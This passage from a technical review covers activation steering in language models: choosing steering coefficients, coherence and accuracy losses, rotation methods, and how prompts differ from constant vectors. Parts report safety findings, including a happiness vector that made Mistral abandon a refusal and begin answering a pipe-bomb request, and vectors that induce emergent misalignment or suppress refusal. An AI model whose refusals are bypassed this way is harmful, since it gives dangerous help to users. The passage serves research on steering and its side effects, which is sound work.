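The judge's instructions were to answer yes if any word in the text was linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. A reply that repeated "happiness" fifty times would count as joyful. The curves therefore show whether the concept appears in the output, not whether the output is readable.

### Measured curves for traits and coherence

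As the coefficient increases, scores for how well a reply expresses the trait usually rise and then fall. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, measured this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits, stock characters such as pirates, and impressions of people such as Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite or for neutral behaviour, and combined them with 20 questions. They took the difference in means at layer 15 and added it with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question.

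As the coefficient increased, trait expression rose, peaked at a low to moderate value and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell steadily from the smallest coefficient on and were close to zero at the largest. Across all trials, coherence averaged 49.3 and relevance 44.0, so much of the steered text was poor. Bas and Novak report that steered models often wrote about the trait instead of answering the question.

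The curves differed between behaviours. A minority, mostly formatting behaviours, benefited from stronger steering, presumably because a judge can still see double spacing in meaningless text. Impressions of public figures did worst and lost quality early. The rest of the ranking is uncertain because two of the paper's results conflict. Stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits in the coefficient experiment, but in the overall comparison personality traits averaged 90.8 and stock characters 67.1. The study also covers only one model and one layer, and its authors suspect that the judge may prefer exaggerated replies to subtle ones.

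The effect of the coefficient also depends on how many examples were used to make the vector. Bas and Novak tested a "vegan" vector with different dataset sizes and coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors made from few examples did best at low coefficients, while those made from more examples kept improving as the coefficient rose. This fits the fact that averaging over more examples reduces the noise in a vector. The coefficient multiplies that noise along with the trait, so a less noisy vector can take a higher coefficient before the noise ruins the text.

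### Persona vectors in both directions

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) set out an automated recipe for making character-trait vectors, which many later studies have adopted, including the two above. The recipe contrasts five system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's question) that ask for a trait with five that suppress it, and averages the activations over all the reply tokens. The paper concentrated on subtracting the vectors to suppress unwanted traits. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) used the same recipe on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but both added and subtracted the vectors. It tested six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (making up facts), humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless).

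Coherence fell whether Izawa and colleagues added or subtracted a vector, but it collapsed at smaller coefficients and more steeply when they added one. When they subtracted one, coherence began to fall once they pushed past the point where the trait was gone. Their explanation is that adding the vector moves the model towards text it would hardly ever write, such as openly malicious advice, whereas subtracting it moves the model towards the neutral replies it already writes. They found this difference between adding and subtracting for all six personas in both models.

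Izawa and colleagues also asked why steering reduces coherence. The residual stream carries everything the model is tracking, including facts, grammar and the user's question, so a vector added there can disturb all of it. Each layer's attention consists of separate units called heads. In each model, the researchers found three heads in one layer that contributed most to every persona, and they then steered only the output of those heads. To compare methods, they computed the average trait score each could reach while coherence stayed at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this was 60.7 with the three heads and 17.8 with the residual stream.

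Steering the heads gave the best score in 20 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that part of the lost coherence comes from where people add the vector, not from the trait itself. Steering the heads may be harder in larger models, because in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-30B they were spread over several layers.

### Loss of general ability

Steering can make a model worse at answering questions even when its writing stays fluent. Researchers usually check this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school and university subjects, on which guessing scores 25%. The oldest figures come from Panickssery and colleagues, who steered Llama 2. Braun notes that coefficients of 1 and −1 lowered its score by only a couple of percentage points, while large coefficients made its open-ended text worse according to both GPT-4 and human readers.

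The loss was even smaller for persona vectors. Izawa and colleagues found that MMLU scores changed by at most 0.5% for every persona except hallucination. But the scores stayed this stable even at strengths where the model's ordinary replies had become incoherent. A multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter, so it is a poor test for text that goes wrong over several sentences. A user who checks a coefficient with MMLU alone could easily accept one that produces nonsense. Two other common checks did little better. Perplexity, which measures how surprising the steered text is to the unsteered model, showed no clear relation to coherence. IFEval, a test of following instructions, declined only modestly and later than coherence did.

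Other vectors do lower MMLU scores, sometimes by a lot. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares three ways of steering Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion. At the coefficients chosen for use, one method lowered the score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion, and at higher coefficients it could push the score below 25%. A second method lowered the score by 16 points for honesty but only 4 for compassion. According to the paper, the honesty loss was larger because the model's activations on neutral text already lie on the wrong side of the boundary that this method uses for honesty, so the method corrects text that needs no correction. The third method stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered model at every coefficient. The loss therefore depends heavily on the rule for adding the vector, even for the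 same model and trait.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found little damage, as MMLU scores held up across the range of coefficients it used for steering. It set each coefficient as a fraction of the average activation length at the layer. By contrast, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that MMLU scores always fell as they increased the coefficient of their evil vector. They also cite an experiment by Stickland and colleagues (2024) in which strong steering sometimes did as much harm as halving the computation used to train the model.

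Lost accuracy may depend less on the trait itself than on how it is produced. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) studies feature steering, a related method that strengthens features already identified inside the model. Steering Llama 8B to be emotional or creative while it answered MMLU questions strongly changed its style and drastically reduced its accuracy. Asking for the same behaviours in a simple prompt did not do comparable harm, so the paper attributes most of the damage to changing the activations. Llama 70B showed the same pattern with smaller losses.

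### Effects on other behaviour

A vector can also change behaviour that is not obviously related to its trait. Vogel gave Mistral a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, then asked how to make a pipe bomb. The unsteered model refused. With the happiness vector at a coefficient of 1.4, which Vogel calls fairly weak, the model called the question fantastic, used emoji, and began listing materials.

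Geometry explains some of this. A control vector pushes along every direction it overlaps with, as with the earlier honesty vector that also carried formality. If another trait's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the control vector, the push along that direction is one-fifth of the push along the vector itself. Raising α increases both pushes in proportion, but behaviour may not change in proportion, because a model that is close to complying with a request may need only a slight push.

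A more serious case is emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vector could do the same without changing the weights. Cao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same 6,000 programming requests, and used the average difference between their activations as the vector. They added it to the original model at four middle layers while the model read the prompt and wrote its first few tokens.

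They then gave the steered model harmful requests, most of which had nothing to do with code, and counted the answers that were both harmful and reasonably coherent. These made up 0.32% of answers at α = 1, 37.38% at α = 2.5, 12.78% at α = 3 and none at α = 5, the strongest setting. The share fell to zero because the model had become incoherent, not because it had become safe again. Its average coherence fell from 94 out of 100 at α = 1 to 4 at α = 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count.

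In the main experiment, Cao and colleagues steered six models from three families with α = 3. Each steered model gave harmful answers more often than both its original version and the version trained on insecure code. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of harmful answers on one of the two sets of requests was 2.24% originally, 0.64% after training on insecure code, and 20.45% with the vector.

These results are limited evidence about ordinary control vectors for two reasons. First, Cao and colleagues made their vector from a model deliberately trained to behave badly, not from contrastive pairs, and vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect. Second, their tests consisted of harmful requests, so a high score mainly means that the model had stopped refusing. Emergent misalignment in the original sense is a broader change in character that includes hostile or deceptive answers to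 harmless questions.

The widest survey of side effects for vectors of the usual kind is the benchmark *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025). It compared five methods of steering three small models to refuse less, make up fewer facts or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Three of the methods add a vector, with whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. The other two remove a direction from the activations, so they need no coefficient. The researchers discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by more than a fixed amount.

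Reasoning typically changed by less than 2% in every case, although the main tests of it were short multiple-choice questions, which may miss the same problems as MMLU. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to prolong the conversation, changed most, and in the worst case a score dropped by 76%. Suppressing refusal also made some models worse at simple moral judgments, by up to 26%. That result applies more to removing a direction than to adding one, since the methods that add a vector had little success in suppressing refusal.

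Some side effects went in opposite directions in different models. Steering against made-up facts moved the political opinions of Gemma 2 2B to the left by up to 28% and those of Llama 3.1 8B to the right by up to 25%. Siu and colleagues suggest that models represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the directions for unrelated traits overlap, and that these overlaps differ between models. They present this as a hypothesis and don't test it.

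Stronger steering made the side effects worse. When Siu and colleagues dropped the limit on changes to ordinary prompts and chose the most effective setting, they got more of the intended effect on refusal and made-up facts, but the unintended changes often more than doubled. Steering only when a prompt resembled the targeted kind prevented many of these side effects. This method worked badly for bias, because prompts about bias looked too much like ordinary ones.

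Even two vectors for the same purpose in the same model can have different side effects. Siu and colleagues made two vectors to stop Llama 3.1 8B from inventing facts that appear in no source, one with PCA and one with a difference in means. Both worked, but the PCA vector also made the model more faithful to documents in its prompt, while the difference-in-means vector made it less faithful.

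## How is a good coefficient found?

The size of the push depends on the coefficient, the length of the vector and the length of the activations. The length of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both lengths differ between models and layers, so a user who copies a coefficient from a published experiment may get a much stronger or weaker push than the researchers did.

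### Three ways to write the same strength

Some researchers add the raw difference in means at whatever length it has. *Steering Awareness* (2025) does this deliberately, so the data determine how much a coefficient of 1 adds. Other researchers first divide the vector by its own length, which makes α equal to the length they add. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, multiply this unit-length vector by a fraction of each token's activation length. The fraction is the relative strength:

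relative strength = |α| × (length of v) / (length of h)

Suppose that a raw vector has length 5 and the activation has length 50. With α = 2, the user adds a length of 10. The same change looks different in each convention:

| Convention | What the coefficient multiplies | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | The vector at its own length, 5 | 2 |
| Unit length | The vector scaled to length 1 | 10 |
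| Relative | The vector scaled to the activation's length, 50 | 0.2 |

Mixing up the conventions can ruin the output. A coefficient of 2 adds a length of 10 in the first convention, 2 in the second and 100 in the third, which is twice the length of the activation. The right coefficient also depends on the layer. If the activations at a later layer have length 200, the same raw vector needs a coefficient of 8 to reach a relative strength of 0.2.

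*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides by the average activation length at the layer instead of each token's own length. This makes little difference for the last token of a prompt. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) found that the lengths of last-token activations in four models typically varied by only 2.5% to 7.3% around the average for the layer.

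Relative strength predicts general damage well. In Raj's experiments, its rank correlation with the loss in predicting Wikipedia text was 0.82. But it doesn't predict how much of the trait will appear, and Raj still had to choose a layer and a coefficient separately for each model and behaviour.

### A procedure for choosing the coefficient

The following steps need only a vector, some prompts and a way of scoring replies:

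1. Choose the layer and the token positions, and keep them fixed. Changing either one changes what a given coefficient does.
2. Collect two sets of prompts that played no part in making the vector. Use one set for choosing the coefficient and save the other for the final test.
3. Generate replies at widely spaced coefficients of both signs, including zero.
4. Score the trait and the coherence of each reply separately, since a single combined score can hide a fall in one behind a rise in the other.
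5. Find where the text breaks down. Search more finely below that point for the highest trait score that keeps coherence above a minimum set in advance.
6. Test the chosen coefficient once on the saved prompts.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration. They continue the example above, so α = 1 is a relative strength of 0.1. The last three rows come from the finer search.

| α | Relative strength | Trait (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) |
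|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.4 | 4 | 52 |
| −2 | 0.2 | 9 | 84 |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 93 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 66 | 88 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 85 | 47 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 38 | 8 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 75 | 84 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 81 | 76 |
| 3.5 | 0.35 | 84 | 63 |

The text has broken down by α = 4, even though the trait score is highest there. With a minimum coherence of 80, the best coefficient is 2.5. A minimum of 85 would give 2, and a minimum of 70 would give 3. The trait score at the "best" coefficient therefore ranges from 66 to 81 depending on the threshold the user picks, so the best scores of two papers that use different thresholds can't be compared.

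These averages are also uncertain. With 50 prompts and a standard deviation of 20 in the coherence scores, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points, so the true coherence at α = 2.5 could be below 80. A cautious user would choose 2, or score 200 prompts, which halves the margin. The final test matters because the best score in a search is usually partly due to luck, and testing on new prompts removes that part.

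The fifth step follows a strategy that Taimeskhanov and colleagues draw from their theory of steering strength. They first look for the largest coefficient the vector can have before the model clearly degenerates. Below that limit, they choose the coefficient that makes the concept most present while keeping the loss of quality within a set bound, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. They suggest two signs of degeneration: nearly all the probability goes to a few tokens, or the output stops depending on the prompt. A user can check for both by comparing the next-token probabilities for a few unrelated prompts, before generating or scoring any replies. This narrows the range of coefficients, but the user still has to search within it.

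Xenos and colleagues use a version of the second step, reporting the highest trait score among settings where fluency and adherence to the prompt are both above 85%. The adherence requirement rules out fluent replies that ignore the question.

### Does the chosen value hold up?

Raj tested a strict form of this procedure on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024. Raj computed the vectors as differences in means from multiple-choice questions, scanned every layer with coefficients of 1 and −1, then tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 at each of nine layers around the best one. The chosen layers were near the middle in three of the models, but about two-thirds of the way up in Qwen2.5 7B.

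With the layer fixed, Raj picked the coefficient that changed the behaviour most without lowering the score on any of three ability tests by more than a set limit. The limit applied to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, not to the average. Raj then tested each setting on new questions without changing it further.

The effect on behaviour held up almost perfectly. The average change in the probability of the chosen answer was 0.125 on the selection questions and 0.124 on the new ones. The limits on lost ability held up less well:

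| Allowed loss | Settings other than α = 0 | Passed both checks on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The poor result with the 1-point limit may be partly noise, as Raj acknowledges. If steering changed whether the model was right on 5% of 1,500 questions, with equal numbers of gains and losses, the margin of error would be about 1.1 points. A harmless coefficient could then fail that limit by chance. A 3-point limit seems more realistic for tests of this size.

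Passing the chosen tests did little to prevent losses on other tests. With the 3-point settings, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.24 points on average. Raj used only 64 of its problems, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 settings, but the average is large enough to concern anyone who needs the model to do arithmetic.

Not every effect carried over from multiple-choice questions to written replies, either. Raj had another model rate replies from 0 to 4. The sycophancy score changed as intended, from 2.29 without the vector to 1.35 with it subtracted and 2.77 with it added. The score for making up facts rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether Raj added or subtracted the vector. Some steered replies in Llama 3.1 never ended. People who want to steer written text should calibrate on written text, even though this takes much more computation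 than reading off the probability of an answer letter.

Two studies tested whether the gap between a vector's positive and negative examples predicts how well it steers, but neither gives a way to calculate the best coefficient without a sweep. Bas and Novak found that vectors with a larger gap did not steer better across their 50 behaviours (a correlation of −0.045). Braun found that separation did predict reliability, but used a measure that divides the gap by the spread within each group. The two findings may not conflict, because the measures differ and Bas and Novak describe theirs inconsistently, once as a gap in activations and once as a gap in trait scores.

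### Aiming for a target

Even a carefully chosen coefficient is a compromise between prompts, since some activations already contain more of the trait than others. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, replace the fixed amount with a fixed destination. They made vectors for instructions such as "answer in lowercase" from pairs of prompts with and without the instruction, and scaled each vector to unit length, written u. For every token they compute

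c = z̄ − h · u

and add cu. Here h · u is how far the activation already extends along the direction, and z̄ is the average of that quantity on prompts that contain the instruction. If z̄ is 12, an activation at 4 gets a push of 8 and one at 11 gets a push of 1. One at 15 moves back by 3. All of them end up at 12.

With no instruction in the prompt, four small models followed the format about 10% of the time by accident, and about 30% of the time with steering. When the prompt did contain the instruction, steering still noticeably improved results for two of the four. The rule adds no new number to tune, but the user still has to find a good layer. Stolfo and colleagues checked for loss of fluency when choosing the layer, but a few outputs still contained nonsense or repetition.

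With a fixed destination, the user can't turn the trait up or down. Stolfo and colleagues therefore chose c by hand for reply length, which has no single correct value. In one example, a film plot shrank from 324 words at c = 0 to 203 at 10, 81 at 20 and 23 at 40. For including or excluding particular words, they started from the formula and then searched nearby values. They used the formula without a search only for formats, which a reply either follows or doesn't.

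*CorrSteer* (2025) also takes its coefficients from successful examples. It steers with features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features, and sets each feature's coefficient to its average strength over examples where the model did the task well. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues' formula, this one doesn't subtract the feature's existing strength, so a token where the feature is already fully active would end up with about twice the usual amount.

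### Checking the effect on the next token

A rule can also measure how much steering changes the output and reduce the strength when the change is too large. This is a simple kind of feedback control. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026), which steers models acting as agents, adapts such a rule from earlier work by Scalena and colleagues (2024). For each new token, the program considers a list of candidate strengths and picks the largest one that satisfies

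Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p_α(y) ) ≤ ε

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the steered probabilities p_α are from the unsteered probabilities p. In the earlier example of the late employee, the divergence equals the rise in cross-entropy. If the candidates for α were 0.5, 1 and 2 and the limit were 0.3, the rule would give α = 1, where the divergence is 0.27.

For small α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues' formula for the rise in cross-entropy also gives the divergence, so the largest allowed strength is about √(2ε / Var(M)). This limit is low at tokens where the vector would change the probabilities a lot, and higher where it would hardly change them, such as in the middle of a long word.

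This caps the change at each token, whether the change is wanted or unwanted. If ε is too small, the trait never appears, so a user has to calibrate ε much as they would have calibrated α. The method also takes extra compute, because each candidate needs its own pass through the layers above the steered ones.

### Rotating instead of adding

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Suppose an activation has length 50 and is at right angles to the control vector. Adding a control vector of length 10 turns the activation by 11.3 degrees and lengthens it to 51.0, while adding one of length 50 turns it by 45 degrees and lengthens it to 70.7. Later layers still add updates of roughly their usual size, so those updates make up a smaller share of the sum. Rotating the activation instead turns it by the same angle but keeps its length at 50. The two methods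 are nearly the same at low strengths, so rotation should matter mainly for strong steering.

The setting is now an angle, which has the same geometric meaning in every layer and model and can't grow without limit. But the choice of plane matters. Angular Steering, an earlier method, rotates activations within one fixed two-dimensional plane. Xenos and colleagues included it in a test of steering three models towards basic emotions, with the fluency and adherence requirements described above:

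| Model | Unsteered | Rotation in a fixed plane | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.5 | 18.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.7 | 22.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23.2 | 27.2 | 78.9 |

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that rotating an activation within a fixed plane often can't bring it to a chosen cosine similarity with the target, because most of the activation lies outside the plane. Turning each activation directly towards the target avoids this problem. The user sets the final cosine similarity, so the method is a destination rule, like Stolfo and colleagues' formula.

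Nguyen and colleagues' own method, COAST, goes further. Many activations have the same length and the same alignment with the target, just as many places on Earth share a latitude. COAST looks for the one that disturbs other features least. It minimises

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where x is the steered activation and Σ is a table of weights computed from activations on ordinary text. Changes along directions that ordinary text uses heavily cost more.

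For example, let h be (0, 0.6, 0.8), where the first number is the target feature and the other two are features A and B. The user wants 0.6 of the target. A direct rotation shrinks A and B in proportion and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). If a squared change to A counts ten times as much as one to B, it is better to keep A fixed and reduce only B, which gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). The length is still 1, and the weighted total of the squared changes to A and B falls from 0.17 to 0.07.

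At equal steering success, COAST kept up to 20 points more accuracy on other tasks than adding a vector did. But its accuracy, averaged over steering strengths, was within 0.33 points of direct rotation's in all four models, and direct rotation was ahead in two of them. Most of the benefit over addition therefore seems to come from the rotation, not the weights in Σ. COAST also slows generation by 0.9% to 4% and needs a sample of ordinary text, a step size and a number of steps, so direct rotation looks like the better choice for most users.

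### Steering less, or not at all

Dalili and colleagues also rotate activations, and reduce the angle in two situations. The first is when the activation already points towards the desired behaviour. They multiply the angle by

s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ cos))

where cos is the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction of the trait, and κ sets how sharply the strength changes. With κ = 2, s is 0.88 at a similarity of −0.5, 0.5 at zero and 0.12 at 0.5.

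The second is when the prompt looks unfamiliar. A vector made from questions about common misconceptions has no obvious use in a mathematics problem, but ordinary steering applies it there anyway. Dalili and colleagues score how close the prompt's last activation is to the examples behind the steering direction, and rank this score among those of known, relevant prompts. If the prompt is more unfamiliar than a fraction r of them, they multiply the angle by

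g = min(1, (1 − r) / (1 − p))

With p = 0.9, prompts up to the 90th percentile of unfamiliarity get full steering, a prompt at the 95th gets half, and a prompt more unfamiliar than every reference prompt gets none. The program computes g once per prompt and keeps it for the whole reply, so the steering strength doesn't adjust if the reply moves to another subject.

The complete method had the best average result in 11 of 12 cases, which covered truthfulness, helpfulness and toxicity in four models. On the truthfulness test, which also rewards informative answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.0 unsteered, 61.0 with an ordinary control vector and 68.1 with the complete method. Accuracy in mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to that of the unsteered model. Removing g made the method worse at preserving this accuracy, and removing s made the answers less informative.

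The full method has at least five settings and made generation 32% slower. A version with a quarter of the data and fewer steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but scored 1.8 points lower on the truthfulness test. A user can also adopt only the check for unfamiliar prompts. Dalili and colleagues built a simpler version of this check, based on the distance to the nearest examples of the undesired behaviour, and added it to four steering methods, including an ordinary control vector. All four then scored close to the unsteered model in mathematics and general knowledge, but the check lowered their truthfulness scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The check is probably the most useful addition to a plain control vector for a model that handles many kinds of request. It should work less well when relevant and irrelevant prompts look alike, as Siu and colleagues found when they steered against bias.

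Another way to steer less is to stop early. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steer only the last token of the prompt, or that token and a few after it. The change can still affect the rest of the reply through attention and the words already written. In tests on four models and five tasks, short steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout the reply and preserved general abilities better. A stronger push at one token can sometimes replace a weaker push at several, so anyone who shortens the steering has to sweep α again.

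### Several layers or several vectors

A vector added at one layer stays in the residual stream, so vectors added at several layers add up. Vogel steered 13 layers at once. Assuming that activation lengths stayed constant, a relative strength of 0.05 at each layer would total 0.65 if all 13 vectors pointed the same way, and 0.18 if they were all at right angles to each other. Vectors for one trait at neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions, so a coefficient that works at one layer will often be far too high when used at 13.

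One approach is to steer fewer layers. *Selective Steering* (2026) rotates activations only at layers where the averages for the positive and negative examples point in broadly opposite directions. This rule picks the layers automatically, but the user still has to choose the rotation angle.

Two vectors at the same layer interfere if they overlap. Suppose that two unit-length vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the user adds each with a coefficient of 4. The push along the first direction is 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, and the push along the second is also 6. To get 4 along each, the user has to solve

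α₁ + 0.5α₂ = 4
0.5α₁ + α₂ = 4

which gives about 2.67 for both coefficients.

This correction fixes the vectors' geometry but may not fix the model's behaviour. Raj steered one behaviour and measured another, for all 42 ordered pairs of the seven behaviours. The tests covered seven depths in four models, all at a relative strength of 0.2. The cosine similarity between two vectors had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the effect of steering with one vector on the behaviour tied to the other. When the signs were ignored, the correlation was 0.04, so vectors with more overlap did not tend to have larger side effects.

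Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. They didn't merge the vectors because earlier work had found that merging mostly failed. In Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, adding the vectors separately improved the format and length of replies together, and worked for lowercase text combined with avoiding a given word. They expect problems when two instructions conflict.

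Each added vector also multiplies the number of calibration runs. Testing every combination of nine coefficients per vector takes nine runs over the prompts for one vector, 81 for two, and 729 for three. A faster approach is to tune each vector alone, keep the ratio between their coefficients, and sweep a single factor that multiplies them all. The sweep adds only nine runs, though it can miss a good combination with a different ratio.

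## How does a prompt act inside the model, and how does a vector differ?

An instruction in the prompt can affect later tokens only through attention, so its influence on each token depends on that token's own activation. Constant steering adds the same vector, with the same coefficient, to every steered token.

### How an instruction reaches later tokens

An attention head computes three lists of numbers from each token's activation: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, which gives each key a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then outputs the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

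Suppose that an instruction is a single token, and that the exponentials of all the other scores add up to 8. The instruction's share of the attention is then exp(s) / (exp(s) + 8), where s is its own score:

| Score of the instruction | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 0.11 |
| −2 | 0.02 |

The instruction therefore has a large effect on tokens whose queries match its key and almost none on the others. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) gives the example of a user who has told an assistant that they hate jazz. While that sentence is in the context, attention recomputes its effect for each new question, so the sentence can change a playlist without affecting an answer about tax. A constant vector made from the same sentence would push both answers equally.

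Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive what such a token does to a head's output when it stands at the start of the text:

t′ = a·b + (1 − a)·t

Here t is the output without the instruction, b is the instruction's value and a is its share of the attention. *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (2021) had already described a as a gate. The formula can also be written as

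t′ − t = a(b − t)

Since a and t differ between tokens, the change differs in both size and direction. With a control vector it is αv everywhere.

The formula also implies that, within one layer, no instruction at the start of the text can change how a token ranks the other earlier words by attention. Suppose a token gives three earlier words weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the instruction takes a fifth of the attention, these weights become 0.4, 0.24 and 0.16. All three shrink by the same proportion, so the first word still gets the most attention of the three.

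### Measuring what a prompt does

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat prompting as a form of activation steering that the model carries out itself. They first generate a reply with the instruction in the prompt. Then they run the model on that reply twice, once with the instruction in front of it and once without, and subtract the activations:

Δᵢ = hᵢ (with the instruction) − hᵢ (without it)

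Δᵢ is what the instruction adds to the activation at token i of the reply, just as αv is what a control vector adds. The reply has to be the same with and without the instruction, because otherwise Δᵢ would also include the effect of different words.

A prompt would be equivalent to a constant vector if all the differences lay along one direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢz, and were the same size at every token. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the second condition fails. They measured the length of Δᵢ in replies from Llama 3.2 3B that an instruction had made sycophantic. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and hardly any at others. Other models and traits showed similar variation.

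The strongest changes tended to fall on sentence markers and on what Heyman and Vandeputte call branching points, where the reply can still turn towards the trait or away from it. In one of their examples, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and the sycophantic reply says "I wholeheartedly share your sentiments". Once the model has written "I wholeheartedly", it is almost certain to agree, so the instruction presumably has little effect on the next word. A constant vector is applied just as strongly there, which may be one reason it damages the text.

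The first assumption, a single direction, seems to suit personality traits better than formatting. For several types of format instruction, training a single direction to reproduce the prompt's changes barely reduced the error. Some of these instructions also contain a number, as in "include two sections", and a vector for "sections" doesn't specify how many.

Heyman and Vandeputte also measured what each layer adds, separately from what earlier layers have already done. In some layers the instruction changed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the user's question. They found that in 8 of 9 combinations of model and trait, the layer that Chen, Arditi and colleagues had identified as most effective for persona vectors was the last one where the prompt made a large contribution, or the one right after it. This suggests that steering works best in the middle layers because the model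 has by then added most of the instruction's effect and still has enough layers left to turn it into text.

### A vector with a different strength at each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's replacement model keeps the single direction but lets the strength vary:

h ← h + α·λ(h)·z

λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b)

Here w is a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number (unrelated to Petrov and colleagues' b). Training sets w and b along with z. If w·h + b is −0.5 at one token, 0.3 at the next and 2 at a third, then λ is 0, 0.3 and 2. With α = 1 and a z of length 10, the model adds nothing at the first token, a vector of length 3 at the second and a vector of length 20 at the third. The user can still change α to make the trait stronger or weaker everywhere.

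The design imitates attention. How much an attention head takes from an instruction depends on how well a query, computed from the token's activation, matches the instruction's key. In the replacement model, w serves as the key. Stolfo and colleagues' rule, which moves every activation to the same point along the direction, also varies the size of the push from token to token. But the rule is meant to make the trait equally present at every token, and Heyman and Vandeputte argue that prompts don't do this.

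For each personality trait, they collected 1,000 replies to prompts that asked for the trait, using five instructions and 20 questions. They discarded replies that were incoherent or lacked the trait, so that the model would learn only from prompts that had worked. They then adjusted z, w and b to minimize the squared difference between the steered activations and the prompted ones. One version steers a single layer and another steers all layers. Varying the strength steered better than a constant vector on most of the benchmarks they tried.

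They also tested whether the replacement has the same effect inside the model as the prompt. For new questions, they computed

relative error = ‖Δ (prompt) − Δ (replacement)‖ / ‖Δ (prompt)‖

where the double bars mean length. An error of 0 is a perfect copy, and an error of 1 is no better than leaving the model unsteered. For comparison, they computed the same error between instructions that asked for the same trait in different words. From layer 10 onwards in Llama 3.2 3B, the version that steers all layers came closer to the prompt's activations for sycophancy than these equivalent prompts did.

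That result is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose the effect of each of the five instructions combines a part common to all of them with a part of its own, and that their own parts are equally long and unrelated. Two instructions then differ from each other by about 1.4 times as much as either differs from the common part. A model trained on all five would learn mostly the common part, so it should come closer to any one instruction than another instruction does. The result still shows that a fairly simple formula can capture most of what the sycophancy prompts have in common.

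The strength may not have to vary from token to token. A constant vector trained in the same way and added at every layer also had a low error. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute its effect to the right tokens. When a vector was added at only one layer, the error at that layer was above 1, which is worse than no steering, but it fell below 1 in later layers. Token-specific strength therefore seems to matter most when steering a single layer, as most people do.

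A small error also doesn't make the two states identical. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove under some assumptions that a steered activation almost never exactly matches one produced by a prompt.

### Priors and evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) explain both methods with Bayes' rule in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They treat the model as if it assigned a probability to a concept, such as "I am answering as a narcissist". Bayes' rule combines a prior, the probability before any evidence, with the evidence. In their account, examples in the prompt provide evidence, while a control vector changes the prior.

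Bayes' rule is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because the prior and the evidence then add up:

log-odds = c + kα + γN^(1−δ)

N is the number of examples in the prompt, and c, k, γ and δ are constants that the researchers fit separately for each model and concept. c is the log-odds with no vector and no examples, and each unit of α adds k to the log-odds. γ scales the effect of the examples, and δ makes each further example count for less than the one before.

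The term kα comes from the linear representation hypothesis. If a linear formula gives the log-odds of a concept from an activation, then adding αv to the activation raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to α, regardless of the text.

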